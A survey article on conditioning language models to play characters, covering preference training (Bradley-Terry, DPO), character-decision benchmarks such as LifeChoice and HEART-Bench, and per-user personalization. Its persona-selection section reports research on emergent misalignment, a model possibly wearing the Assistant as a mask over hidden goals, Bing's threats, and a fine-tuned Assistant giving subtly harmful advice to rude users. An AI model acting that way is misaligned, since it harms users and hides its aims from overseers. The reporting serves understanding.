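# Persona and Character Conditioning of Language Models for Role-Play

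## Personas, post-training and learning from preferences

Persona conditioning is any method that makes a language model's output depend on an assigned identity, or persona, with its own facts, voice, traits, values and goals. The model receives a written description of the persona, called a character profile. Developers use the technique for game characters, companion chatbots, tutors and simulations of social groups. The same chat model can answer as a pirate in one conversation and as Socrates in the next without any change to its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Early systems mostly copied how a character talks. In *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026) trace a move from this towards reproducing what the character would decide.

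Researchers use "persona" loosely, often as a synonym for trait, role or character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes stiffly at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, because persona and situation together predict behaviour.

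*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts personas by where their content comes from.

- A demographic persona stands for a group. The prompt "You are a mathematician" is enough to create one, since the model falls back on statistical stereotypes in its training text.
- A character persona is a well-known individual, real or fictional, with a record in books, biographies or films. Socrates is one.
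- An individualized persona comes from one particular person's data and changes as more data arrives, as with a digital clone built from someone's past conversations.

A persona can combine these types. Socrates as a private philosophy tutor is a Greek philosopher, a specific man, and a profile that develops through interaction with one pupil. The profile serves the user, which is a separate aim from portraying a character.

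### From next-word prediction to a reply in character

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this distribution as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

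In pre-training, developers adjust a model's weights until its predictions fit a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, called post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

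Post-training also teaches the model a fixed conversation format. A chat template labels each message as system, user or assistant and joins the messages into one sequence. The system prompt comes first and holds the developer's instructions, which the user normally does not see. Lambert's example prompt describes the model as a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The model processes the system prompt as text like the rest of the sequence, but post-training makes it follow the prompt far more closely than a base model would.

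Persona conditioning then amounts to drawing a reply from

p(response | persona, history, message)

where the history is the conversation so far and the message is the user's latest turn. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the persona, the history, the message and the part of the reply already written. A developer can act on this expression in more than one place. Rewriting the character profile changes what stands after the bar. Training changes p itself, and can build a character so firmly into the weights that the prompt no longer needs a profile. It is also possible to leave both alone and alter the model's internal activations while it runs.

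*R²A* (2026) splits the expression into two factors: the probability that a given profile and context lead the model to a particular persona state, z, and the probability of the response given z. Summing their product over every possible z recovers the original expression. The split describes behaviour and does not require two separate modules inside the network. It distinguishes two kinds of failure. Given a profile of a bitter, well-read old soldier, the model may adopt the wrong character, such as a stock gruff veteran, or it may adopt the right one and write him badly.

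### Why a model can play characters at all

When Shanahan and his co-authors wrote in 2023, a simple way to build a chatbot was to give a base model a preamble describing a helpful agent, some sample dialogue, and then the user's words. The most plausible continuation of this text is whatever a person fitting the description would say next, so on their account the model role-plays the agent in the preamble. It can do this because its training text is full of novels, screenplays, interviews and biographies, and predicting those well requires predicting many kinds of speaker.

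They then qualify the metaphor. A human actor in a scripted play has settled on a character before the curtain rises, and a language model has not. Shanahan and colleagues compare it instead to an improviser who maintains a whole distribution of characters ("simulacra") consistent with the conversation so far, and who narrows it with each line. Their illustration is the game of twenty questions. Ask a chatbot to think of an object, question it, give up and request the answer, and it will name something that fits all its replies. Regenerate that last response and it may name a different object that fits equally well. No object was fixed at the start. (They note that a hidden monologue could fix one, and many current models do write out reasoning before they reply.)

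A ten-line persona profile fits many possible characters, and the model's choice among them depends on the conversation. This is how users drew threats and declarations of love from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Once the exchange resembled a love triangle, the chatbot was likely to continue as a rejected lover. "Role play with large language models" concludes that there is no authentic voice underneath and that it is "role-play all the way down". This argument concerns base models, however, and nearly every model people now use for role-play has had heavy post-training.

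Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to those systems. They argue that pre-training produces a model that can simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that answers when nobody has assigned another persona. They predict that training a model to give a certain output to an input makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would respond that way. This would explain a strange result called emergent misalignment, in which models trained to insert security vulnerabilities into code began to express a wish to harm people, because someone who sabotages code unasked is more likely to be malicious in general.

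Evidence from model activations supports the same conclusion. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. In OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training checkpoints, usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Adding those early directions to the activations of the finished chat model still pushed its answers towards the trait. Post-training had weakened some traits without building new ones. Evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Marks and colleagues also cite work on an "Assistant Axis", which places the default Assistant near helpful human professionals.

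The paper leaves open how much of a chatbot's behaviour its account covers ("overall unsure how complete") and sets out a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is a neutral simulation engine and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the character. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, a crude routing mechanism switches personas to serve an aim that no single persona has.

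One of their own experiments is evidence against the purest version of the engine view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails). The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the base model typically put the odds near even. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. They also expect that much more post-training could make the account less accurate. Most of the results they survey were known before they wrote, so they have used the account more to explain results than to predict them.

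*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The resulting Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats where the user turned rude, compared with 0.9% when the training set had no such stories. It gave no harmful advice when the user stayed polite. Other runs used arbitrary quirks, with helpful characters talking about bees after hearing "don't" and dismissive characters talking about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk more often. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it picked up more of the dismissive characters' quirks.

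The paper describes these results as complicating the persona selection model, because third-person stories are not direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and no familiar type of person answers "don't" with facts about bees. The objection seems to apply more to the idea of selection than to the idea that the Assistant is a character. Traits pass between characters who resemble each other, which suggests that the model represents the Assistant and fictional humans in much the same way. But training can evidently attach new behaviour to a type of character, as well as choose among the types learned in pre-training.

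Anyone who writes a persona prompt for role-play is therefore asking for a second character from a model whose developers have already worked hard to give it a particular one.

### Learning from examples and from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of post-training. Developers collect example conversations and train the model to predict the responses token by token, using the same loss as in pre-training but usually leaving out the prompts. If the responses are a character's lines, the model learns to write similar ones. But the method only shows the model what to write, and has no way to mark a plausible reply as wrong.

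A preference pair consists of two responses to the same input, with one marked as better. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" response need only be better than the alternative shown; both may be poor.

To turn such choices into numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score, or reward, r. The probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

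P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With rewards of 2 and 1, A has a 73% chance of being preferred. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. A gap of 3 gives about 95%.

A reward model learns these scores. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss for each pair is −log σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A is the score of the chosen response and r_B is the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

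In reinforcement learning, the chat model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the divergence between the chat model and a frozen copy of its earlier self. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, and that without the penalty the chat model can drift away from such text or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

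Their own method, DPO, drops the separate reward model. The penalized problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the frozen model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities:

r = β log(π / π₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the frozen copy. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. For a prompt x, what remains is a loss that the chat model can minimize directly:

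loss = −log σ( β log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

The loss falls as the chosen response gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the starting model. At the first step, the model being trained and the starting model are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of B by 3, then with β at 0.1 the bracket becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the largest updates.

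DPO is popular and takes little compute, but its loss depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Lambert points out that both probabilities often fall during training, with the rejected response's falling faster, which can shift probability to text that appears in neither. He also reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better, possibly because the model learns from its own new responses rather than a fixed set of pairs.

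LLM judges now do much of the labelling instead of people. An LLM judge is a language model that receives grading instructions, the prompt and the candidate responses, and returns a verdict. Developers use these judges to mark preference pairs for training and to score finished systems. A widely used judging prompt tells the model to ignore the order and length of the answers, because judges can be biased. Lambert notes that GPT-4, long a common judge, favours longer answers and answers that resemble its own.

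### Whose preferences the pairs record

These formulas don't identify the person or character whose preference counts. The data contain a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and Rafailov and colleagues assume that the choices come from "some latent reward model" which nobody can observe.

Suppose a model plays a miserly innkeeper in a fantasy game, and a penniless traveller asks for a bed. In response A the innkeeper sends him to the stables, and in response B he offers the best room for free. Many labellers will choose B if asked which reply they would rather receive, but they should choose A if asked which reply this innkeeper would give. Training with the same code and loss on the answers to each question will produce two models that behave in opposite ways. If half the labellers answer one question and half the other, Bradley-Terry fits a reward gap of zero between the responses,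 and the pair provides no training signal.

The prompt matters as much as the preference label. If a dataset leaves the character profile out of the prompt x, the reward model cannot score the same reply differently for a miserly innkeeper and a generous one, so it learns an average preference across innkeepers. Lambert criticizes ordinary chatbot training more generally for using a single reward function to represent the preferences of many people in many situations.

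## What a character's preferences are

A character such as Jean Valjean, the former convict in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, gives a model several things to reproduce:

- Facts: what has happened to him and what he knows. He spent nineteen years in prison and later became a respected mayor under a false name.
- Voice: his vocabulary, tone and manner of speaking.
- Traits: lasting tendencies in his behaviour, such as reserve and physical courage.
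- Values: what he thinks important, such as honesty and justice.
- Choices: what he does when he has to take one course of action and give up the others.

A model can match a character's voice and biography and still make a choice the character would not. In *Les Misérables*, a court is about to convict a stranger mistaken for Valjean. Suppose a model playing Valjean speaks gravely of his years in prison, declares that he cannot let an innocent man suffer, and then quietly hires the man a good lawyer. The speech sounds like Valjean and contradicts nothing in his biography, but in the novel he goes to the court and gives himself up.

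Early tests of role-play mostly measured voice and knowledge. A model can copy both by imitating style and looking up facts, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Character is Destiny*. Choices are harder to copy because a profile rarely lists what the character would do in a new situation.

### A ranking of actions

A character's preferences are a ranking of the available actions, given the character profile and the situation. If c is the profile and s is the situation, then

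a ≻ b given (c, s)

means that the character described in c would choose action a over action b in s. The ranking concerns what he would do, which can differ from what he would enjoy. Silence would let Valjean keep his freedom and his position, and he still ranks confession above it.

The profile needs to specify which point in the story it describes, because a character's preferences can change. When Valjean first leaves prison, he is bitter enough to steal silver from the bishop who shelters him, and a profile that stopped there would give a different ranking. *ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to rank a character's real action above out-of-character ones, gives the example of a reformed miser. An off-the-shelf model has him punish his clerk, as he would have done before he reformed.

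Some choices are close, so we can give each action a score r(c, s, a) and use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into probabilities. If confession scores 0.4 points higher than silence, Valjean confesses about 60% of the time. The formula doesn't include the reader's preferences, even if the reader badly wants him to escape.

A recorded decision shows only part of how a character ranks the options. Four options make six pairs, and the decision shows the character's preference in the three pairs that include the chosen option. The order of the three rejected options remains unknown.

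### LifeChoice

Xu and colleagues built LifeChoice, the first large test of whether models can predict characters' decisions. It contains 1,462 decisions from 388 novels, each with four options. The researchers started with character descriptions, chapter summaries and analyses written by literary experts for the website SuperSummary. They used GPT-4 to identify a major decision for each key character, the motive behind it and the chapters that explain it. GPT-4 then generated a question with the character's real decision and three alternatives that would be plausible for an arbitrary person. Ten students rated the questions, and the researchers dropped the questions with low scores.

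In the question about Valjean, he can keep silent, persuade the accused man to run away, go to court and reveal the truth, or look for a legal loophole that saves them both. The correct answer is to reveal the truth. The scenario wrongly places his adopted daughter, Cosette, with him already, although in the novel he fetches her only after the trial. The students who checked the question missed this mistake, which makes confession look like a greater sacrifice than it was.

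The text before a decision was too long for most models of the time to read directly, so the researchers condensed it into a description of the character and a set of passages from the book, which they call memories. The usual way to find such passages is to search for text that resembles the question, but this works poorly when the reasons for a decision are in a different part of the story. For instance, one question is what Jaime Lannister, a knight in *Game of Thrones*, will do about an invading army of the dead. A search on that question will find passages about the army, but his decision depends more on his talks with Brienne, another knight, and on his sister's deceit.

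Xu and colleagues' method, CHARMAP, searches in two steps. A model first reads the description and the question and identifies the episodes in the character's life that are relevant to the decision. The system then uses those episodes as search queries. The model that plays the character receives the description, the retrieved passages and the question.

| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy | Accuracy with the motive added |
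|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages only | 35.66% | 78.24% |
| Description written by a model | 47.02% | 86.47% |
| Description written by experts | 55.17% | 90.23% |
| Expert description and passages | 62.92% | 95.46% |
| CHARMAP | 67.95% | 96.87% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The best result for any model given a condensed profile without CHARMAP was 62.92%, and Claude 3.5 scored almost as high.

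Some of the added motives reveal the answer. The one for Valjean says that he "decides to turn himself in", and a model can match that to an option without understanding his character, so the right-hand column is weak evidence about anything except reading comprehension. The large gain from adding the motive therefore only weakly suggests that models could act on a motive once they knew it, and that the hard part was working out which motive mattered.

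People scored 92.01% after reading the full text up to each decision, though this figure comes from three students and six novels they had never heard of. When they saw only the CHARMAP profile, they scored 74.78%, against 68.10% for GPT-4. Most of the gap between people and GPT-4 therefore came from information missing from the profile. Giving models of that generation more text did not close the gap. Claude 3.5 scored 64.83% with the long text and 67.13% with CHARMAP.

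These numbers are now out of date. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) enlarged the dataset to 2,512 decisions from 470 books for the published version of their paper. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.47% for CoSER 70B, a role-playing model based on Llama 3.1 and trained on material from novels. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. In the same paper, training an 8-billion-parameter model with written criticism of its attempts raised its score from 67% to 80%.

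The best models have roughly reached the human score from 2024, but the conditions differ. Sun and colleagues supplied a biography of about 6,500 tokens instead of the novel. They report a sample of 100 questions in one place and 600 in another. If the sample was 100, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's score would be nearly seven points either way.

### Whether the canon supplies the right answer

LifeChoice treats the canon, the source text's own account of what a character said and did, as the answer key. The argument for doing so runs roughly as follows:

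1. In a good novel, the author makes characters act in keeping with who they are.
2. The text before a decision contains enough about the character to work out what that decision will be.
3. So the decision in the book is the action that the character ranks highest among the options.
4. A model can reliably pick that action only by understanding the character.
5. So accuracy on such questions measures how well a model reproduces the character's preferences.

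This is attractive because anyone can look up what Valjean did in the courtroom, but nobody can settle a disagreement about what he would do in a modern office.

However, characters sometimes do what the plot requires, such as entering a haunted house so that the story can continue. Xu and colleagues concede that authors sometimes write illogical choices, and they had GPT-4 sort the motives for characters' decisions into character-driven ones, such as personality and values, and plot-driven ones, such as pursuits, puzzles and betrayals. Their percentages add up to more than 100, but plot-driven motives account for a third of the decisions or slightly more. With CHARMAP, GPT-4 scored 70% on decisions driven by personality and 55% on those driven by puzzles or secrets. With only a description of the character, it scored 62% on personality and 49% on intrigue. With only retrieved passages, it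 scored 36% on personality and 54% on intrigue.

Judging by the scores, many plot-driven questions seem to depend more on following events than on knowing the person. Some plot-driven scenes do reveal character as well as quiet ones, because people still make choices under pressure. But it would be better to report scores for plot-driven and character-driven questions separately, and to treat only the character-driven score as evidence about preferences.

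Another problem arises when several options are in character. Sun and colleagues include a question about Amelia Choquet, a police cadet whose professor demands sex and threatens to expel her if she refuses. The correct answer is that she rejects him and refuses to be intimidated, and another option is that she reports him to the academy. A defiant cadet could do both, but a model that picks reporting him scores zero. Valjean's decision is not obvious in advance either, since Hugo has him agonize all night and nearly stay silent.

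Suppose a character could plausibly take either of two actions and would take the one in the book 60% of the time. Even a perfect model of the character, which always picks the likelier option, would match the book on only 60% of such questions. The students' 92% accuracy suggests that such questions are uncommon in LifeChoice, at least for readers of the whole text, although six novels are a small sample. Read as a ranking, the answer key shows only that the character took one action over the others, which may also have been in character. Training data that labels those other actions out of character may teach a model to play Valjean more narrowly than Hugo wrote him.

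Memorisation could invalidate the measurement, because a model trained on *Les Misérables* and its study guides can recall the ending. To limit this, Xu and colleagues excluded books with more than 5,000 reviews on Douban, a Chinese review site, and replaced names and places with placeholders. They also tested GPT-4 on thirty books published after its training data ended. It was about as accurate on these as on books with few reviews, and markedly more accurate on books with more than 5,000.

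This is reasonable evidence that memory added little to GPT-4's score on obscure novels. Oddly, though, their worked example comes from a world-famous novel. Douban reviews are also an imperfect guide to how much English text about a book a model has seen, and newer models may have trained on books that had not yet been published in 2023. Overlap with CoSER's training books is a smaller worry. Sun and colleagues found that it affects roughly a tenth of LifeChoice's questions, so even if CoSER 70B answered all of those correctly, it would have needed about 93% on the rest to reach its overall score.

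*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing its characters. It gives 11 characters 1,000 synthetic memories each and places them in the same 64 situations, producing 673 questions. The wrong options are other characters' responses to the same situation, so each is in character for someone else. Psychology experts chose the right answers by comparing candidate responses against the character's full profile. Three other experts answered a sample of 176 questions without seeing the answer key, and all three picked the keyed answer on 89% of them.

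The researchers gave the models the character's occupation and some retrieved memories, but not the personality profile. Without the memories, the models scored close to chance. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 64.9% with the memories and 77.7% when the researchers also supplied the profile. On a subset of 150 questions with the profile hidden, psychology undergraduates averaged 80.8% and the best model scored 64.0%.

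GPT-5.4 scored 87% on LifeChoice but only 37% on HEART-Bench. Memorised plots may explain some of the difference, but HEART-Bench is also harder. In one question, the character files the same complaint in all four options, which differ only in whether she does it alone and briefly or rallies other people and moralises. HEART-Bench also relies on expert judgement instead of what the author wrote, which allows some of the disagreement that using the canon avoided.

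### What a character says and what it does

When a character has no canon, asking the model what the character believes or wants is a poor way to determine its preferences, because the replies are a poor guide to behaviour. *ANIMASK* (2026), for example, describes a character who represents her ruthless persona accurately in interviews but then makes the same cautious choice the model makes with no persona.

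Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested this with the Trust Game, an experiment from economics. The first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. They asked three open models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Gemma 2 27B) how attributes such as age, education and openness would affect the amount sent. They then had each model play 50 personas as the first player and compared the predicted order with the actual one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

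When the question included the rules of the game, the median correlation across attributes was between 0.40 and 0.50, depending on the model. Without the rules, it was between 0.49 and 0.80. For openness, the order each of the three models predicted exactly matched the order in its later play. For education, the correlation was negative in every model, however the researchers phrased the question. Most attributes have only a few levels, so a single swap can change these correlations a lot, and the medians are more informative than the result for any one attribute.

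Adding a model's own predictions to the role-play prompt raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When the researchers supplied beliefs that differed slightly from the model's own, behaviour followed them poorly, with correlations of 0.30 for the larger Llama, −0.14 for the smaller one and 0.08 for Gemma. This matters for fiction because an invented world imposes many beliefs on the model. If an author wants a country where the old are reckless and the young are careful, stating that rule in the prompt may not be enough to make the characters follow it.

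In a version with several rounds, each model predicted how much a persona would send to a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5. The predictions mostly got worse as the horizon grew from one round ahead to six. All three models predate the now-common practice of reasoning at length before answering. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that such reasoning could improve consistency, but they did not test this.

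Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, questioned the characters themselves rather than asking the model what it expected of the people it would play. They gave each character an age, gender, region and education, and in some runs told it to take a firm stance. Each character then answered a short survey on its own. The survey measured its opinion on a topic, from 1 to 5, and its openness to persuasion. Topics ranged from Coca-Cola versus Pepsi to taxes. Finally, the characters talked in pairs, and an LLM judge scored how far they agreed, from 1 to 5.

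The broad patterns of agreement looked human. With Gemma-3-12B playing the characters, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with identical opinions to 1.90 for pairs at opposite extremes. Pairs of more open characters also agreed more. Five of the nine small open models in the study passed the test for the first pattern, and seven passed the test for the second.

The models did badly on closer tests. Pairs who both strongly liked something scored 4.8 for agreement, but pairs who both strongly disliked it scored only 2.6, and no model treated the two kinds of pair alike. Instructions to hold a firm stance raised agreement between opponents by 0.20 points with Gemma-3-12B, when they should have lowered it. Among pairs with opposite opinions, the least open characters agreed the most. Someone reading any one of these conversations would probably notice nothing wrong, because the inconsistency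 is visible only when the conversation is compared with the survey answers.

The figure for shared dislike may partly reflect errors by the judge, which could mistake two people complaining about the same thing for disagreement. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters. The expected results come from theories of human behaviour, but Mooney and colleagues did not put pairs of people through the same procedure, so people may share some of these failures.

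## Fitting a character versus fitting a user

The description "impatient, plain-spoken, distrusts doctors" gives the model a character to play if it follows "You are" in a prompt. If it follows "The user is", it describes the person the model is talking to, who may want short answers and reasons for any medical advice. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides research on personas into role-play, where the persona is the model's, and personalization, where it is the user's. A single application can do both.

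Per-user preference tuning adapts a model's answers to what one user prefers to receive. It uses the same preference pairs, reward models and Bradley-Terry formula as training for a character.

| | Fitting a character | Fitting a user |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences count | The character's, as the profile describes them | The user's |
| Where the labels come from | The canon, or judges who know the profile | The user's own ratings and choices |
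| The right answer | What the character would say or do | The reply this user would choose |
| What an error looks like | A coward volunteers for battle | Someone who wants two sentences gets two pages |
| What may change over time | The character, as the story moves on | The user's tastes, needs and circumstances |

The biggest practical difference between fitting a character and fitting a user is who can supply the labels. Developers can hire a hundred readers of *Les Misérables* and collect thousands of labels for Valjean. Only the user can say which replies they prefer, and they will not make a thousand comparisons. Most methods for fitting users are attempts to cope with this shortage of labels.

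### Learning from a handful of choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) states the problem formally. Each user u has an unknown reward function R_u, which scores every possible reply to a prompt. The system is given a few pairs of replies, often between 5 and 15, along with the user's choice in each pair, and has to predict the user's other choices. The choices are scarce, and they come without reasons. Someone who picks a short, polite, sceptical reply may have liked any one of those qualities.

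Much of the work on this problem uses PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from 1,500 people born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants filled in a survey and then talked to some of 21 language models, usually in six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and the top-rated model continued the conversation. Kirk and colleagues wanted people to disagree, so they asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. They also told the models to limit answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

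The survey asked which qualities people wanted in a model, and these answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. The topics or task design may explain part of the gap. Still, a system that only asks users what they like will probably learn less than one that also tracks what they choose.

*Meta Reward Modeling.* People's tastes overlap, so a system can learn most of what it needs from other users. In the method of Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, every user's reward function is a weighted mix of the same base functions:

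r_u(x, y) = w₁ φ₁(x, y) + w₂ φ₂(x, y) + …

Here x is the prompt and y is the reply. The system learns the base functions φ from all users' choices, and only the weights w are specific to each user, so fitting a new user means estimating a few weights.

Suppose φ₁ measures brevity and φ₂ measures detail, although real base functions have no such labels. Both weights start at 0.5. A short reply scores 2 on φ₁ and 0 on φ₂, and a long reply scores the reverse, so the two tie. The user picks the short one. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, with a step size of 0.1, moves the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The model now predicts about a 60% chance that the user will prefer the short reply.

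The starting weights matter a lot when the system takes only one such step. During training, the system takes the step using a tenth of a user's data and measures the loss on the rest. It then adjusts the shared starting weights and base functions so that the same step would have produced a lower loss. Users whose choices the model still predicts badly count for more in this adjustment, which keeps the majority's taste from dominating.

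*SynthesizeMe.* Ryan and colleagues' own method describes the user in words:

1. A language model reads a prompt and two replies, guesses which reply the user chose and explains why. The system throws away explanations that led to a wrong guess.
2. It does this for ten random samples of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
3. The model turns those explanations into a short written persona of the user.
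4. With the persona as context, the system searches for the past choices that work best as examples.

The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of an LLM judge or a reward model. A user could read and correct such a persona, but not a list of weights. However, the personas are only roughly accurate. PRISM participants had each written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a model. When GPT-4o-mini compared these statements with personas written by Llama 3.3 70B, it found a strong match 56% of the time if both belonged to the same person, and about 47% of the time if they belonged to different people.

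A fixed persona also fails for someone who wants brief answers while driving and long ones at home. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes a new assessment for each message. It reads some of the user's past choices, describes what the user probably wants in the current situation, turns that description into weighted criteria and scores each reply against them. They first trained the model on assessments written by OpenAI's o3, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions and, at half the weight, assessments that covered the user's stated criteria. The last stage added harder pairs.

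P-GenRM also uses the histories of similar users, as film recommendation systems do. It sorts users into 50 groups by taste. In the best-performing setup, it writes 16 assessments from the user's own history and 8 from the histories of the most similar users. It then averages the scores within each set and adds the two averages.

*Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model writes, with no separate scoring step, by using activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations while it runs. To find a direction, the system runs the model twice over an old query and its recorded response, first preceded by other items from the same user's history, then by items from strangers' histories. The difference between the activations in the two runs gives the direction. For a new query, the system retrieves the directions from the most similar past items,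 averages them and adds the result as the model writes. Du and colleagues concede that the difference may reflect the topic or length of the added items as well as the user's taste.

New history takes effect without retraining. On headline writing, FleetPilot scored 0.182 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference. Prompting with examples scored at most 0.167, and the best system with separately trained parameters scored 0.178. On a test of choosing and filling in web functions for a user, FleetPilot reached 85.7% accuracy, and prompting with three examples reached 84.2%.

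The headline test rewards a model for writing what this journalist would have written, which is a different target from what the journalist would like to read. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) allows either the user's own text or the user's judgements to serve as the reference. These can conflict. A novelist may want research notes in plain sentences and would be annoyed to get them in her own prose style. A model that copies her prose is playing her as a character, even though researchers classify the work as personalization.

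### How much personalization gains

Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models. It covers 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM users with at least five response pairs each. They included only pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed strongly, so the questions are harder than usual. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to run the main methods on this benchmark, where random guessing scores 50%.

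| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge that knows nothing about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Reward model trained on all users, not personalized | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| The same kind of reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one assessment | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own and 8 borrowed assessments | 75.9% | 68.1% |

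Training on everyone's choices, without personalization, raises the uninformed judge's score by about eleven points on each dataset. P-GenRM with a single assessment adds another 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. Comparing P-GenRM with an untrained judge would therefore exaggerate the value of knowing the user, because much of the improvement comes from learning what people in these datasets generally like.

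The assessments borrowed from similar users contribute little. With 32 assessments from the user's own history and none borrowed, P-GenRM scores 75.6% and 67.7%, which is within the margin of error of the best setup. With 8 borrowed assessments and none of the user's own, it scores 66.9% and 57.7%, below the unpersonalized reward model. Borrowing mainly saves some computation, since 24 assessments then perform about as well as 32.

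The written personas in SynthesizeMe also have a mixed record. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.7% with no information about the user, 53.7% with a persona and 62.0% with examples of past choices. Adding the persona to the examples did not change the score. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did gain from personas, but the margins of error are about four points. A description of a person seems to lose much of the information in their choices. Demographic details did not help the larger model either. Its score on PRISM was 54.4% without them and 53.9% with them.

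Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling on a less heavily filtered version of PRISM, where it predicted 65.3% of choices. A reward model trained on all users without personalization predicted 64.4%. Part of the gain comes from a newer underlying reward model than most competing methods use. With the older one, Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.9%, so the method itself adds about half a point. The gain was larger on Reddit summaries, where each user had supplied more choices. Using more than two base functions brought no noticeable improvement, probably because a few ratings per person are not enough to draw finer distinctions.

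For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, accuracy was only about 38%, below the 50% expected by chance, even with the extra weight on difficult users. This is weaker evidence of neglected minorities than it appears, because each user had only about three test conversations. With so few, picking out the lowest scorers afterwards guarantees a low average even if every user is equally predictable.

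Better evidence for personalization comes from how much people's preferences differ. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each user and compared these rankings with the ranking for all users. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry and 0.43 with Elo ratings. Such a large gap between two ways of analysing the same kind of votes suggests that noise accounts for some of the apparent disagreement, but even a correlation of 0.43 is low enough to allow for considerable differences in taste.

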